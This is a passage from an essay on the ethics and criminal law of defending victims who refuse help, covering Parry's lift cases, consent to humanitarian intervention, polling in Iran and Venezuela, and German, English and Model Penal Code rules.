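A rescuer who has to guess whether a refusal is valid can be wrong in two ways. If she overrides a valid refusal, she kills an attacker without justification and wrongs the victim, who has to live with a killing he tried to prevent. If she honours an invalid one, an innocent person who would have wanted her help dies, and the murderer may have succeeded by frightening him into refusing it.

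Let *p* be the probability that the refusal is valid, *W* the badness of overriding a valid refusal, and *L* the badness of honouring an invalid one. Overriding has the lower expected badness when (1 − *p*)*L* > *pW*, or equivalently when *p* < *L*/(*L* + *W*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the rescuer should act whenever the refusal is more likely to be invalid than valid. If honouring an invalid refusal is three times as bad as overriding a valid one, she should act unless she is at least 75 per cent sure that the refusal is valid.

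Nobody can measure *L* and *W* precisely, but comparing them shows how the threshold should vary. When an attacker has no excuse and intends murder, *L* is probably larger than *W*. Either mistake results in a death, but the person who dies if the rescuer wrongly stands aside is innocent. *W* is much larger when the attacker is the victim's child, and *L* is smaller when the attacker intends only to kidnap the victim for six months.

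A valid refusal remains decisive under this calculation. If the rescuer is certain that the refusal is valid, *p* is 1 and the formula never supports overriding it, however large *L* is. The stakes affect only how sure she needs to be. This is an advantage over Feinberg's sliding scale, which requires a more voluntary choice as the danger grows and so risks setting the highest standard for people who are about to die. A pacifist who calmly explains his convictions to a rescuer, out of the attacker's hearing, has given her about as much evidence as anyone could. If she still isn't sure, she should be able to say what else he could have told her.

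## Defending a group when some members refuse

When a rescuer must defend either all of the victims or none of them, she cannot respect everyone's wishes if the victims disagree. Suppose a man with a saw is about to kill five people in a lift, and only some of them want her to intervene. If she shoots him, she saves all five, including those who told her not to. If she holds her fire, all five die, including those who begged for help. *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* calls this a multiple-victim case.

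The same is often true in war. An army that stops a government from massacring a minority protects both the members who wanted it to come and those who wanted it to stay away. Many writers on humanitarian intervention, which means using military force in another country to protect people there from grave abuse, say that the army needs those people's consent, but they rarely say how many must agree. The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that there is any principled way to decide.

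### Majority consent and the single consenter

Parry uses a case called Elevator 2 to test whether defending a group requires that a majority consent, or at least not refuse. Four of the five people in the lift refuse defence because they are committed to non-violence, and the fifth asks the rescuer to shoot. The bullet will kill only the attacker. Majority rule forbids the shot, but Parry thinks the rescuer may clearly take it, even if the five belong to one family. The other four may not decide by vote whether the fifth man lives, though they may settle smaller matters that way, such as where to have lunch.

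Parry adapted this case from Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman. In their best-known example, which Bowen also discusses, the American Confederacy has won its independence and kept slavery, and the North is considering an invasion to end slavery. Under majority rule, the North could invade only if most of the enslaved people welcomed it. Altman and Wellman find this implausible, and deny that a group has such "normative dominion over its members".

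A slave's refusal would rarely be free from pressure, but the example works even if most of the enslaved people refused freely, because they feared what a war would do to their children. Someone who wanted to be free should still not have to remain a slave because his neighbours judged the risk differently.

Majority rule may be more suitable when less is at stake, a possibility Parry leaves open. In a bloodless invasion, the main thing to defend is self-government, which people can only have collectively. A majority that prefers to submit then has a better claim to decide for everyone than four pacifists in a falling lift do.

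At the other extreme, Jeff McMahan and Helen Frowe hold that a group's refusal can block defence only if it is unanimous. If even one person consents, or has not validly refused, the others' refusal does not block it. This view gives the right result in Elevator 2, and it still seems right if the lift holds twenty pacifists and one man who wants to live.

In practice, a large group can never refuse unanimously because, as McMahan and Frowe each point out, it will include people who cannot validly refuse, such as young children. If every adult in a besieged town told an army to stay away, the toddlers would still not have refused. Their parents can hardly refuse rescue for them, since courts do not normally let parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save a small child's life.

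For McMahan, then, the usual requirements of a just war, above all proportionality, settle nearly all the questions that people expect consent to settle. Refusals still matter as evidence. Bowen mentions that foreign governments may misjudge a war because of their own motives, that local people know the dangers better, and that an intervention is more likely to succeed with their help. On this view, a general who learns that most of the population is against her should recheck her estimates, but she may go ahead if they hold up.

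### When a bystander will die too

Parry agrees with McMahan and Frowe about Elevator 2 but thinks they generalise from an unusual case. The four pacifists have used the Power of Prudential Exclusion, so the rescuer may not count the benefit to them. But she doesn't need to, because the fifth man's life is enough to justify killing a liable attacker, just as it would be if he were alone. This also answers Buchanan's objection that a consent rule based on opposition to paternalism would require everybody to agree. The rescuer saves the four pacifists against their will, but she doesn't justify the shot by the benefit to them.

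In Elevator 3, the rescuer has a grenade instead of a rifle, and the blast will also kill a bystander. Four of the five victims again refuse. She needs a lesser-evil justification, and Parry assumes, for illustration, that she must save at least five people to justify killing one bystander. If nobody had refused, she would be permitted to throw the grenade. Since four have refused, only the fifth victim's life counts in favor of throwing it, and saving one innocent person does not justify killing another.

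Under Parry's rule, the benefits to members who have not refused must justify all the harm the defence will do. As a quick test, he suggests that the rescuer imagine the refusers do not exist and ask whether she could justifiably cause the same harm to innocent people to save the others.

A simplified reconstruction turns this test into a formula. Let *n* be the number of victims, *r* the number who validly refuse, *b* the number of bystanders whom the defence will kill, and *t* the number of lives that the rescuer must save for each bystander killed. Defence is permissible only if

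*n* − *r* ≥ *t* × *b*

and at least one non-refuser remains, since somebody's good has to justify killing the attacker even when no bystander is in danger. The formula assumes that every victim will die without help and that the defence will save them all.

Suppose that *t* is 5 and that saving 100 victims will kill two bystanders. The rescuer needs ten non-refusers, so she may act even if 90 of the victims refuse. The remaining ten may all be small children. If there are only 12 victims, she still needs ten non-refusers, so the defence is permissible if two refuse, but a third refusal would make it impermissible.

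The table compares the three rules, again with *t* set at 5. The first two columns assume that the defence must also be proportionate when the rescuer counts everyone's life. All five cases meet this condition.

| Case | Majority consent | One consenter is enough | Parry's proportionate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator 2: 4 of 5 refuse, no bystander dies | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| Elevator 3: 4 of 5 refuse, 1 bystander dies | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |
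| Elevator 3\*: 1 of 5 refuses, 1 bystander dies | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| 90 of 100 refuse, 2 bystanders die | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| 3 of 12 refuse, 2 bystanders die | Permits | Permits | Forbids |

Parry concludes that the number of victims who refuse matters, not their proportion of the group. This is true when the rescuer knows exactly who will die, but in a war she usually doesn't. Suppose that a regime will kill 10,000 people out of a population of a million, that nobody can tell which ones, and that stopping it will kill 1,000 bystanders. To justify those deaths, the intervening army must save at least 5,000 victims who have not refused, or five for each bystander killed. If refusers are as likely as anyone else to be among the regime's victims, the army can expect to save that many only if no more than half of the population refuses. The proportion therefore matters,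 and with these numbers Parry's rule sets the same threshold as majority rule. If the war would kill only 100 bystanders, the army would need to save only 500 such victims and could go ahead even if 95 per cent of the population refused.

Parry also applies his account to people who protest against a war that their own government says will protect them. The British government justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly as a defence of Britain against weapons of mass destruction and terrorism, and protesters answered "Not in My Name". Parry suggests that their refusal did more than express disapproval, because it removed part of the supposed benefit from the case for war. But if only one resident in fifty marched, the benefit would fall by 2 per cent, which would matter only if the war was barely proportionate to begin with.

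Most of this argument rests on philosophers' reactions to cases, which other people may not share. In *A Matter of Principle*, Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026) asked 3,360 American adults about a fictional country whose government was threatening a minority, the Braam, with ethnic cleansing. Each respondent compared five pairs of plans for an American intervention. The plans varied at random in how many of the Braam consented, how many civilians would die on each side, and how likely the intervention was to succeed.

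Respondents were 19 percentage points more likely to choose a plan when almost all of the Braam consented than when almost none did. Raising the chance of success from 50 to 95 per cent had the same effect. Support rose steadily with consent and did not jump when consent passed one half.

These answers fit none of the three rules. Under Parry's rule, a few consenters should be enough when no civilians will die, and consent should matter more as bystander deaths increase. But consent affected support even for plans that would kill no civilians, and its effect did not grow with the number of bystanders who would die. This is only mild evidence against Parry, because the respondents were choosing which plan they preferred. Someone can think that an intervention with 10 per cent consent is permissible and still prefer one with 90 per cent. Dill and colleagues also say that public opinion is no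 guide to moral truth.

### The danger to the refusers

Parry's suggestion that the rescuer imagine that the refusers do not exist overlooks the danger she may create for them. They still exist, as Bowen points out, and they keep their rights against risk just as a single refuser does. In a group version of his paralysis example, the shot carries a 10 per cent chance of death for the five victims, three of whom refuse.

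Bowen assumes that nobody may impose a 10 per cent risk of death on three unwilling people to save two others from paralysis. The rescuer therefore may not shoot. She could shoot if the group contained only the other two, because they accept the risk. She could also shoot if the risk were trivial, because the claims of the two who want help would then be stronger.

Bowen's correction changes the earlier calculation. Suppose that saving the 100 victims will kill two bystanders and will also expose the refusers, but nobody else in the group, to a 5 per cent risk of death. On average, 0.05*r* of them will die, and the rescuer has to add these deaths to the bystanders':

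100 − *r* ≥ 5(2 + 0.05*r*)

The limit falls from 90 refusals to 72. With 72 refusers, there are 28 non-refusers, and the rescuer expects to kill two bystanders and 3.6 refusers. Justifying those deaths requires saving at least 28 people. In the smaller group of 12, the limit falls from two refusals to one. If the non-refusers ran the same 5 per cent risk, the rescuer could expect to save fewer of them, and the limit for the group of 100 would fall to 70.

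This too is a simplified reconstruction. Bowen compares the strength of people's rights and does not add up expected deaths. Some philosophers would deny that exposing twenty people to a 5 per cent risk of death is as hard to justify as killing one person for certain.

This result is odd because the defence cuts each refuser's risk of death from 100 per cent to 5 per cent, yet the rescuer must count that 5 per cent against defending the group. On Bowen's view, this is because the refuser has excluded the benefit from consideration without accepting the danger.

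That is convincing for someone who refuses because he is afraid of the blast, but less so for a pacifist, who may object only to the killing. If the pacifist tells the rescuer that he doesn't mind the danger to himself, he has given up his right against the risk while still excluding his own good from the calculation. She should then leave him out of it altogether, as Parry's version does. To apply Bowen's correction properly, a rescuer would have to know what each person was refusing.

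### Whether refusers should consent for the others' sake

In Elevator 3, a man who wants to live will die because his four companions refused. Altman and Wellman would presumably object that this gives the four dominion over him. Bowen notes that this objection threatens every rule that gives refusals much weight. Even if a rescue needed only 25 per cent consent, a large enough group of refusers could still block it. He accepts that refusers will sometimes block the rescue of someone who wants it. That seems right in Elevator 3. The rescuer could not have killed a bystander to save the man alone, so his companions' refusal leaves him no worse off than if he had been by himself.

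Parry's rule is harder to accept in Elevator 3\*. Four of the five victims want the rescuer to throw the grenade, but the fifth, Rafi, refuses because he is committed to non-violence. Saving four lives is not enough to justify killing the bystander, so under Parry's rule Rafi's refusal makes the rescue impermissible. If the rescuer does only what is permissible, the other four die because of Rafi's principles.

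One objection is that Rafi has no right to refuse. People have a duty to save others when they can do so easily, and Rafi could save four people just by agreeing to be saved, so it would be wrong for him to refuse. The political philosopher David Estlund has argued that when it is wrong to withhold consent, the moral situation may be the same as if the person had consented. If so, Rafi's refusal is invalid and the rescuer may count his life. The same reasoning would apply whenever anyone in a group wanted help, so it would bring back the rule that one person's consent is enough.

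Parry grants that people can owe one another help of this general kind. If Rafi could easily save four people from drowning in a pond by letting others use his body to pull them out, those others might be allowed to use it even if he objected. Parry is also reluctant to excuse Rafi on grounds of conscience, since it is hard to see why a pacifist's integrity should matter more than four murders. He argues instead that nobody has a moral reason to create a lesser-evil justification for killing an innocent person.

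Parry's main example is a trolley that an attacker has sent towards four people. The rescuer could divert it onto a side-track, where it would kill one bystander, but saving four lives is not enough to justify that. Barry is crossing the main track further down on his way to work. If he stays there, the trolley will threaten five people, so the rescuer may divert it. Parry thinks that Barry has no reason to stay, and that if he had already crossed, it would be absurd for him to step back onto the track.

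The danger to Barry might explain this, so Parry changes the case. Jimmy is asleep on a nearby bench, and Barry could lay him gently on the track without waking him. That would also give the rescuer a fifth life to save. Parry thinks moving Jimmy there would be senseless as well as wrong. But if Barry could push the bystander off the side-track to safety, he would have an excellent reason to do so.

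Parry argues that the objection counts the four lives twice. The rescuer has already weighed them against the bystander's life and found that they do not justify killing him. If the same four lives also gave Barry a reason to add a fifth, he would be using them to overturn a result that already gave them full weight. Parry says the same is true of Rafi.

But Rafi, unlike Barry and Jimmy, is already in danger, and the grenade would save him. Barry can walk away and Jimmy is safe on his bench, so using either of them to justify diverting the trolley means putting or keeping someone in danger just so that there is another person to save. Parry observes that it would be strange to regret that there was no fifth person on the track. But it would not be strange for the other four people in the lift to regret that Rafi had spoken up.

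Rafi does not have to create a justification either. As Parry words the consent requirement, a victim who says nothing counts as not refusing, so the rescuer could count all five lives until Rafi told her not to count his. The objection requires only that Rafi has a reason to keep quiet. The other four lives could be that reason without anyone counting them twice.

A better defence of Rafi is that the duty of easy rescue, which may require someone to ruin his clothes or miss his train, does not obviously require him to help bring about the death of a bystander who threatens nobody. Many people who think an engineer may divert a trolley to save five do not think she has to. If the rescuer is likewise free not to throw the grenade, Rafi can hardly have a duty to help her justify throwing it. This will not satisfy those who think she must throw it whenever five lives are at stake, but it explains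 why his refusal need not be wrong.

Parry allows that a refusal that would lead to other victims' deaths might be invalid if it came purely from racist hatred of them. This fits uneasily with the earlier case of a man who would rather die than let a foreigner save him. But that man was giving up only his own life, while someone who refuses out of racist hatred of the other victims would be using his refusal to get them killed.

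### Bombing over cities and mountains

Refusals can also affect how an army fights once it is justified in fighting. Soldiers can often make themselves safer by making civilians less safe. McMahan thinks they may sometimes impose this added risk on civilians who can still expect to gain from the intervention.

Bowen adapts an example of McMahan's in which a regime takes 100 civilians hostage and intends to kill 50 of them. Soldiers can storm the building in a way that will probably kill five hostages and no soldiers, or in a way that will save every hostage but kill five soldiers. Even the first plan raises each hostage's chance of survival from 50 to 95 per cent, so it seems none of them could complain about it. But this reasoning has limits. If a rescuer can pull someone out of a river unharmed but would break her finger doing so, she may not choose a rescue that spares her finger and leaves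 him paralysed.

Bowen argues that the reasoning fails for anyone who has refused intervention. Such a person can complain when soldiers put him in extra danger to protect themselves, even if his overall prospects have improved.

Bowen applies his argument to a bombing campaign that resembles NATO's intervention in Kosovo in 1999. Eighty per cent of a persecuted population, mostly in the cities, welcome the intervention, while the other 20 per cent, mostly in the mountains, refuse it. Everyone can expect to benefit, including those who refuse. Pilots who fly high are safer from anti-aircraft fire, but their bombs are less accurate and kill more civilians. Bowen concludes that the pilots may fly higher over the cities than over the mountains. Over the mountains, they must fly as low as they would have to when bombing the same enemy in a neutral country whose people had nothing to gain.

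Bowen rejects Parry's suggestion of choosing an altitude somewhere in between on the grounds that people in the mountains, unlike people in a neutral country, get something in return for the danger. Bowen says this benefit cannot justify putting them at risk, especially since they have refused it. Similarly, a man who breaks your window owes you a new one, but his willingness to pay doesn't entitle him to break it.

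Bowen's rule can only be approximate, because bombing exposes neighbours to similar risks whether or not they have refused. Some city residents have refused too, and the army needs a lesser-evil justification for exposing them to the greater risk. Some people in the mountains want the intervention, but the army still uses the more accurate bombing there.

The rule also gives people an incentive to lie. Someone who expects the war to go ahead whatever she says could refuse, and then benefit both from liberation and from pilots taking more care. She would be free-riding on the people whose consent made the war permissible.

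Bowen thinks that free-riders act wrongly but that an army should still respect their refusals. A person's decision to give or withhold consent usually counts even if she makes it for bad reasons. Someone who has promised her partner not to let anybody else touch her breaks the promise if she consents to a touch, but her consent still counts. Similarly, most people would not discard a vote cast out of spite.

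The comparison with voting is not quite right, because a spiteful voter wants his candidate to win, whereas a free-rider refuses protection while hoping that the army will come. If she would privately tell the pilots to carry on, there is a case for disregarding her public refusal, as there was with the hostage speaking at gunpoint. But an air force cannot question thousands of people in private, so it would have to treat her refusal as sincere.

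Free-riding is also risky for people who secretly want the war. When one of them falsely refuses it, the benefit to that person no longer counts in the war's favor, and the army may have to justify an additional risk. If enough people do this, the war becomes impermissible and they are not liberated.

### What a survey of the population can prove

Governments often claim that the people they are about to bomb will welcome it. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Vice President Dick Cheney predicted that Iraqis would greet American forces as liberators, but Dill and colleagues note that there were no reliable polls in Iraq at the time. Pollsters have collected some evidence in more recent wars, though usually afterwards.

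GAMAAN, a research foundation registered in the Netherlands, surveyed Iranians about the 39-day war that the United States and Israel fought against the Islamic Republic (*Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War*, 2026). About 40 per cent of respondents regarded the American and Israeli operation as a form of humanitarian intervention, and about 48 per cent disagreed. Forty-two per cent said it was military aggression against Iran, and nearly as many disagreed.

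GAMAAN ran the survey from 20 to 27 June 2026 with the help of three VPN services, which people use to get around internet censorship. It weighted the answers of 31,450 people inside Iran to match the country's literate residents aged 15 and over. A sample that large leaves little random error, but VPN users may differ politically from other residents, and weighting by age or education would not necessarily correct for that.

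The survey is good evidence that Iranians were deeply divided, so it is wrong to claim that "the Iranian people" either welcomed or rejected the war. But it does not show how many people refused. Respondents were judging a war that had already happened, and someone who calls it aggression may still be glad of the result, while someone who calls it humanitarian may wish it had never started. Nor is every Iranian a victim in the relevant sense, which includes only people whom the intervention would protect from an unjust threat.

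Even a perfect count of refusals would not settle whether the war was permissible, because that also depends on how many people the war saved and how many it killed, which opinion surveys don't measure. Suppose that the 48 per cent had all validly refused and were as likely as anyone else to be among the regime's victims. With *t* at 5, an intervention would have to save nearly ten people, rather than five, for each bystander killed, so that five of those saved would be non-refusers. If a fifth of the population were under 15 and all of them counted as non-refusers, the figure would fall to about eight.

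The choice of questions can also change the impression a survey gives. After the shorter war between Israel and Iran in 2025, GAMAAN's *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 12-Day War* (2025) found that 44 per cent of respondents held the Islamic Republic responsible for starting it and 33 per cent blamed Israel. CISSM (2026), a report from the University of Maryland, found that large majorities thought Iran's military had fought back successfully, and that support for the country's missile programme was at a record high. The two results are compatible, since a person can blame her government for a war and still want it to have missiles. But a foreign government that read only the first report could get a very different idea of whether Iranians wanted its help than one that read only the second.

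Polls in Venezuela differed even on closely related questions. American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and a poll that began three days later found that 92 per cent of Venezuelans felt grateful to President Trump, according to CBS News' *Survey shows strong support for U.S. role in Venezuela after Maduro's removal*. CSIS's *Venezuelans Welcome U.S. Intervention, But Hope for a Rapid Democratic Transition Post-Maduro* (2026) describes a face-to-face poll later that month, which found that 55 per cent supported Maduro's arrest.

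Fear may explain part of the gap. More than two-thirds of respondents in the face-to-face poll felt uneasy about discussing politics with their neighbours, and CSIS reports that supporters of the regime were much more comfortable than its opponents. Because Maduro's allies were still in office, people who approved of his capture probably had more reason to hide their opinion from an interviewer than people who opposed it, so 55 per cent may be too low. The first poll asked about gratitude, and a person can be grateful for a result without having agreed in advance to the risks.

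A survey meant to establish consent would have to ask people before the intervention whether they wanted it, and tell them roughly how many civilians it was likely to kill. It should also ask those who say no whether they object to the danger to themselves, to the deaths of others, or to foreigners acting on their behalf. Few regimes that are killing their own citizens will allow such a survey. Dill and colleagues suggest that governments could at least find credible local organisations and ask them what people want. Those organisations may know their own members' views well, but they can't refuse for anyone else.

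## How criminal law treats a rescuer who ignores a refusal

If the rescuer shoots the man with the saw, a criminal court will ask whether she committed an offence against him. The pacifist's complaint has no obvious place in that trial, because he is not the person she shot. The court could enforce his refusal only by convicting her of harming the attacker.

German lawyers call this problem *aufgedrängte Nothilfe*, or imposed defence. Section 32 of the German Criminal Code allows whatever defence is necessary to avert a present and unlawful attack on oneself or someone else, and it does not mention victims who object. In *Grund und Grenzen der Nothilfe* (Basis and Limits of Third-Party Defence), Engländer (2008) asks whether a refusal binds the rescuer at all. If it does, the victim's motive or the value of what he stands to lose might also matter.

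The answers matter because the German right of defence is very wide. A defender generally doesn't have to weigh what she protects against what she destroys, which Engländer notes is unusual internationally. In *§ 16*, a set of lecture notes on self-defence, Kindhäuser explains that a necessary defence of property can go as far as killing the thief. One limit is that the defence can't be grossly disproportionate, so nobody may shoot a man for running off with a bottle of lemonade. Because there are so few other limits, an owner's wish to let the thief go can matter a great deal.

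### What the two grounds of defence imply

Most German lawyers think third-party defence has two grounds. Hefendehl's Freiburg lecture script *§ 12* (2024) describes them as protecting the individual and upholding the legal order, since a person under attack also represents the law against the wrongdoer. Some writers accept only one.

Suppose that upholding the legal order were the only ground, as Eberhard Schmidhäuser argued. The refusal would then make no difference, because sawing through the cable is just as illegal when the victim declines help. But this theory has trouble with another of Kindhäuser's examples, in which a passer-by knocks down a drunk man to stop him driving. Section 32 does not justify the punch, because road safety belongs to the public and no particular person is under attack. Drunk driving is illegal too, so if defending the law were enough, section 32 should cover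 the punch. (The passer-by may have a separate defence of necessity.)

People who accept only the protection of the individual can explain the pacifist's case, but they need a further premise about who holds the right to use force before his refusal binds anyone. As Lazar would point out, the shot protects the pacifist's life whether or not he wants it protected. Hefendehl cites Engländer for the view that the rescuer has no right of her own and exercises the victim's right on his behalf, rather like an agent, who can't carry on after the person she acts for has told her to stop.

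Under the theory with two grounds, whether the rescuer is justified depends on whether she needs both. If either ground is enough by itself, the refusal removes one and she can rely on the other. If she needs both, the refusal leaves her without a justification. *Strafbares Heldentum?* (Mitsch 2022), an article on whether heroism can be a crime, reports general agreement that nobody may defend a victim against his will. That rule makes sense only if the rescuer needs at least the ground that protects the individual.

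Mitsch considers a victim who hits back with no hope of success. He thinks the blow would be vigilante justice if it served only to uphold the law, so he justifies it as the victim's assertion of her own right. That justification is hard to extend to a rescuer when the victim doesn't want her right asserted.

Lawyers also disagree about where the rule fits into section 32. Most attach it to the word *geboten*, which means roughly that the situation calls for the defence. Volker Erb argues instead that a defence the victim does not want isn't necessary. Mitsch complains that *geboten* is so empty that it can support any result. The complaint is serious because the German constitution requires criminal laws to be definite. A court applying the rule would rely on one vague word to convict a rescuer who would be acquitted under the ordinary wording of section 32.

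### Whose right the rescuer exercises

The two sets of lecture notes suggest different rules for a victim who says nothing. Hefendehl allows defence only if the victim agrees to it or can be presumed to agree. This is close to Bowen's version of the consent requirement, and it would forbid a rescuer to defend the silent man in the lift if the rescuer knows he is a committed pacifist. Kindhäuser rules out defence when the victim recognisably wants to accept the loss, for example to spare the attacker. This is closer to Parry's version, under which only a refusal rules out defence.

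A recent German judgment on third-party defence does not settle whether a rescuer may defend someone who refuses help, because the victim in that case had turned to his friend for help. On 12 August 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for criminal cases, decided the appeal of a man who had helped a friend against a blackmailer (3 StR 447/20). The defendant borrowed the blackmailer's phone, which held a compromising photograph, on a pretext and ran off with it. When the blackmailer caught up and demanded it back, the defendant punched him, then deleted the photograph and returned the phone. The court upheld his conviction for the punch, mainly because the phone was already in his pocket by then, so the attack on his friend was over. It added that he should in any case have tried explaining himself first.

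Wagner's commentary on the judgment, *Nothilfe gegen einen Erpresser und ihre Grenzen*, states that the rescuer's right derives from the victim's and cannot go further than it. If the blackmail victim had to try the police first, so did his friend. The pacifist has the right to defend himself but chooses not to use it, so a rescuer who shoots his attacker stays within that limit. His refusal binds the rescuer only on the stronger view that she is using *his* right, and that he decides whether anyone uses it.

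Wagner's principle could make more difference when a son attacks his father. According to Kindhäuser, German law expects close relatives to avoid each other's attacks, or put up with minor injuries, before they do anything drastic in self-defence. If a rescuer's right goes no further than the father's, she has to show the same restraint towards the son even if the father wants her help. This would protect a son who was slapping his father, but hardly one who was cutting the cable of the lift his father was in, since the father couldn't get away and the fall would kill him.

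### Whether a brutal attacker should benefit

Under the usual rule, a rescuer may go to prison for injuring an attacker if the victim begged her to stay away, even if she risked her life to help. Mitsch asks why an especially brutal attacker should benefit from this rule. Brutality can make a refusal more likely, since a terrified victim has more reason to fear that a rescue will go wrong.

Mitsch mainly objects that the punishment doesn't match the reason for it. The court denies the rescuer a justification because she ignored the victim's wishes, but then convicts her of an offence against the attacker. He thinks the attacker has done nothing to deserve that protection.

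A footnote in his article adds that if the rescuer's force is unlawful, it is itself an unlawful attack, and section 32 lets anyone defend the person under attack. A second rescuer could then lawfully kill the first to protect the man with the saw.

Limits in German law would usually prevent this. The second rescuer must use the mildest means that will work, and she can often protect the attacker by taking away his saw. Someone who has wrongfully provoked an attack must also try to avoid it before he fights back, and the man with the saw can do that by putting it down. Engländer asks whether such a limit also binds a helper who provoked nobody. It should, if the helper is exercising the attacker's right rather than one of her own.

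These limits make the second killing unlikely, but the law still has the odd result of protecting the man with the saw from being shot because his victim is a pacifist. Parry and Bowen avoid this result by saying that the attacker stays liable and only the victim has a complaint. A criminal court would find this harder to say because it has to classify the shooting as either lawful or unlawful.

To solve the problem, Mitsch would need a new offence that punished unauthorised defence as a wrong to the victim. This fits the philosophers' view that the complaint belongs to the victim, but it leaves out half of Parry's objection, which is that the rescuer also takes a life without a good enough reason. The offence would have to carry the same penalty whether the rescuer sprained the attacker's wrist or killed him, or else a penalty that increased with the harm to the attacker. An increasing penalty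 would bring back the protection of the attacker that Mitsch wants to avoid.

No such offence exists, and Mitsch rejects an attempt to use the offence of coercion instead. For now, a German court that thinks the rescuer acted wrongly can convict her only of harming the attacker.

### The family that begs for no heroics

Mitsch takes his main example from the textbooks. In it, a gang of youths is raping a man's wife and daughter, wrecking the flat and stealing valuables. His family beg him not to intervene, because he would almost certainly die and they would rather endure the attack than lose him. He fights anyway and injures or kills one of the gang.

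Mitsch concludes that section 32 justifies what the man did. The man's family wanted to protect him, not to improve the gang's position, and they cannot legally forbid him to risk his own life. He may wrong them if his resistance puts them in more danger, but Mitsch sees no reason for that to protect the gang.

The verdict is surely right, but this case is easier than the one in the lift. If the gang is wrecking the man's own home, he is partly defending himself, and nobody else's refusal can take away his right to do that. Mitsch's argument also depends on why the victims refuse. It works for a hostage who sends a police officer away because she fears the officer will die. It doesn't work for the pacifist, who objects to having anyone killed for his sake, or for the father who wants his son to live. Those victims want the attacker protected, so convicting the rescuer of killing him would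 punish her for doing what they asked her not to do.

### Whether a person can refuse to have her life defended

Kindhäuser applies the rule against imposed defence to "disposable" interests, which a person can legally give up. Property is the clearest example. The court decision he cites for the rule concerned people who disrupted a 1951 showing of the film *Die Sünderin* with stink bombs, so it offers little guidance about killing.

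A victim may not be legally able to give up the protection of her life. Section 216 of the Criminal Code makes it a crime to kill someone at her own express and earnest request, punishable by six months to five years in prison. If she can't validly consent to being killed, perhaps she can't validly refuse to have her life defended either, and the rescuer could then ignore her refusal.

But refusing help differs from asking to be killed, and section 216 restricts only what other people may do to someone who asks to die. German law also lets competent patients refuse life-saving treatment. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court went further and recognised a right to choose one's own death and to accept help that others offer. That decision makes it difficult to argue that a person may never give up her own life.

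The reasons behind section 216 might still apply to the refusal of defence. Engländer examines several, including protection against hasty decisions, the danger of abuse, and the taboo on killing. Haste is the most relevant to the lift case, because the pacifist has only seconds to decide and won't be able to change his mind afterwards. That is a reason to disregard a hurried refusal, but it has little force against one he wrote down last week after long thought.

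The danger of abuse is less relevant to refusals of rescue than to consent to being killed. A killer might falsely claim that his victim asked to die, but he gains nothing by claiming that she turned down a rescuer, since he is guilty either way. A bystander who didn't want to get involved might invent a refusal, but this is a reason to demand evidence rather than to ignore all refusals. The taboo on killing seems to support a pacifist victim who refuses rescue, because the pacifist is asking the rescuer not to kill someone.

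The better view is therefore that a person can refuse to have her life defended if the refusal is clear and valid. But a German rescuer can't be sure that a court would agree, and she also takes a legal risk if she walks away. Section 323c makes it an offence to withhold necessary help in an emergency when that help can reasonably be expected. Mitsch notes that the man whose family begged him to stay out of it would be safe from prosecution, because the law does not expect anyone to face almost certain death. A passer-by who could safely telephone the police does not have that excuse. She should call them even if the pacifist has told her not to shoot, because someone who objects to a killing may not object to a phone call.

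### English law and the Model Penal Code

English law has a simpler starting point in section 3 of the Criminal Law Act 1967, which lets a person use "such force as is reasonable in the circumstances in the prevention of crime". The section doesn't mention the wishes of the person being protected, and it applies even if the force doesn't protect anyone in particular. The passer-by who stops the drunk driver can rely on it, since drunk driving is a crime. The common law separately allows people to defend others. Section 76 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, which explains how courts should judge whether force was reasonable, doesn't mention refusals either.

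A victim's wishes can still affect the result. If he has consented to the attack, there may be no crime to prevent, although English law puts a low limit on the injuries a person can consent to. A jury could also take his refusal of help into account. If a man is shoving his brother, and the brother tells a stranger to keep out of it, a jury might well think it unreasonable for the stranger to break the man's arm. A jury would probably be much less likely to convict someone who fired the only shot that could prevent a murder.

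The Model Penal Code is a set of rules that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures to adopt or adapt. Section 3.05 justifies force to protect another person on three conditions:

1. The rescuer would be justified in using the same force to protect herself from such an injury.
2. On the facts as she believes them to be, the victim would be justified in using that force.
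3. She believes that her intervention is necessary to protect him.

None of these conditions refers to what the victim wants. The second comes close to Thomson's claim that the victim's and the rescuer's permissions go together. The pacifist would be justified in shooting the man with the saw, even though he never would, so his refusal does not prevent any of the three conditions from being met.

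The Code takes some account of the victim elsewhere. In some cases, the rescuer must try to get the victim to retreat before she uses force, if she knows that retreating would make him completely safe. The Code's definition of unlawful force also excludes most force that a person has consented to, but not the infliction of death or serious injury. This exclusion would matter for a boxer but not for the pacifist.

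### The lift under all three sets of rules

Suppose the pacifist calmly and clearly tells the rescuer not to shoot. Only a fatal shot will stop the attacker in time, and the rescuer fires. In Germany she has committed an intentional killing, which ordinarily carries at least five years in prison unless section 32 justifies it. Whether it does depends on whether the pacifist can refuse to have his life defended. An English jury would almost certainly acquit her, and the Model Penal Code would justify the shot.

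Now suppose the attacker is only punching the pacifist and will do him no lasting harm. The pacifist again refuses help, and the rescuer breaks the attacker's wrist because nothing gentler will stop him. The German rule against imposed defence is easier to justify in this case, because people have more freedom to accept minor injuries than to accept death.

| Rules | Shooting the man with the saw | Breaking the wrist of the man throwing punches |
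|---|---|---|
| German Criminal Code, section 32 | Disputed. Unlawful if the pacifist can refuse to have his life defended. | Probably unlawful, because he can choose to put up with the punches. |
| English law | Almost certainly lawful, as reasonable force to prevent a murder. | Depends on whether the jury thinks it reasonable, and the refusal may count against the rescuer. |
| Model Penal Code, section 3.05 | Justified. | Justified if she believes that so much force is necessary. |

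Parry's exception for minor force is hard to fit into the German rule. If the rescuer merely sprains the attacker's wrist while taking his saw away, her defence under section 32 still depends on whether the victim's refusal binds her, just as it would if she had killed the attacker. She might be able to rely on the general defence of necessity in section 34, which, unlike section 32, weighs the interests at stake. English law can deal with the sprained wrist more easily, because a jury can find that spraining it was a reasonable way to prevent a murder. But juries don't give reasons, so an English pacifist could not know in advance whether a jury would give his refusal any weight.

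## Arrest and prosecution against the victim's wishes

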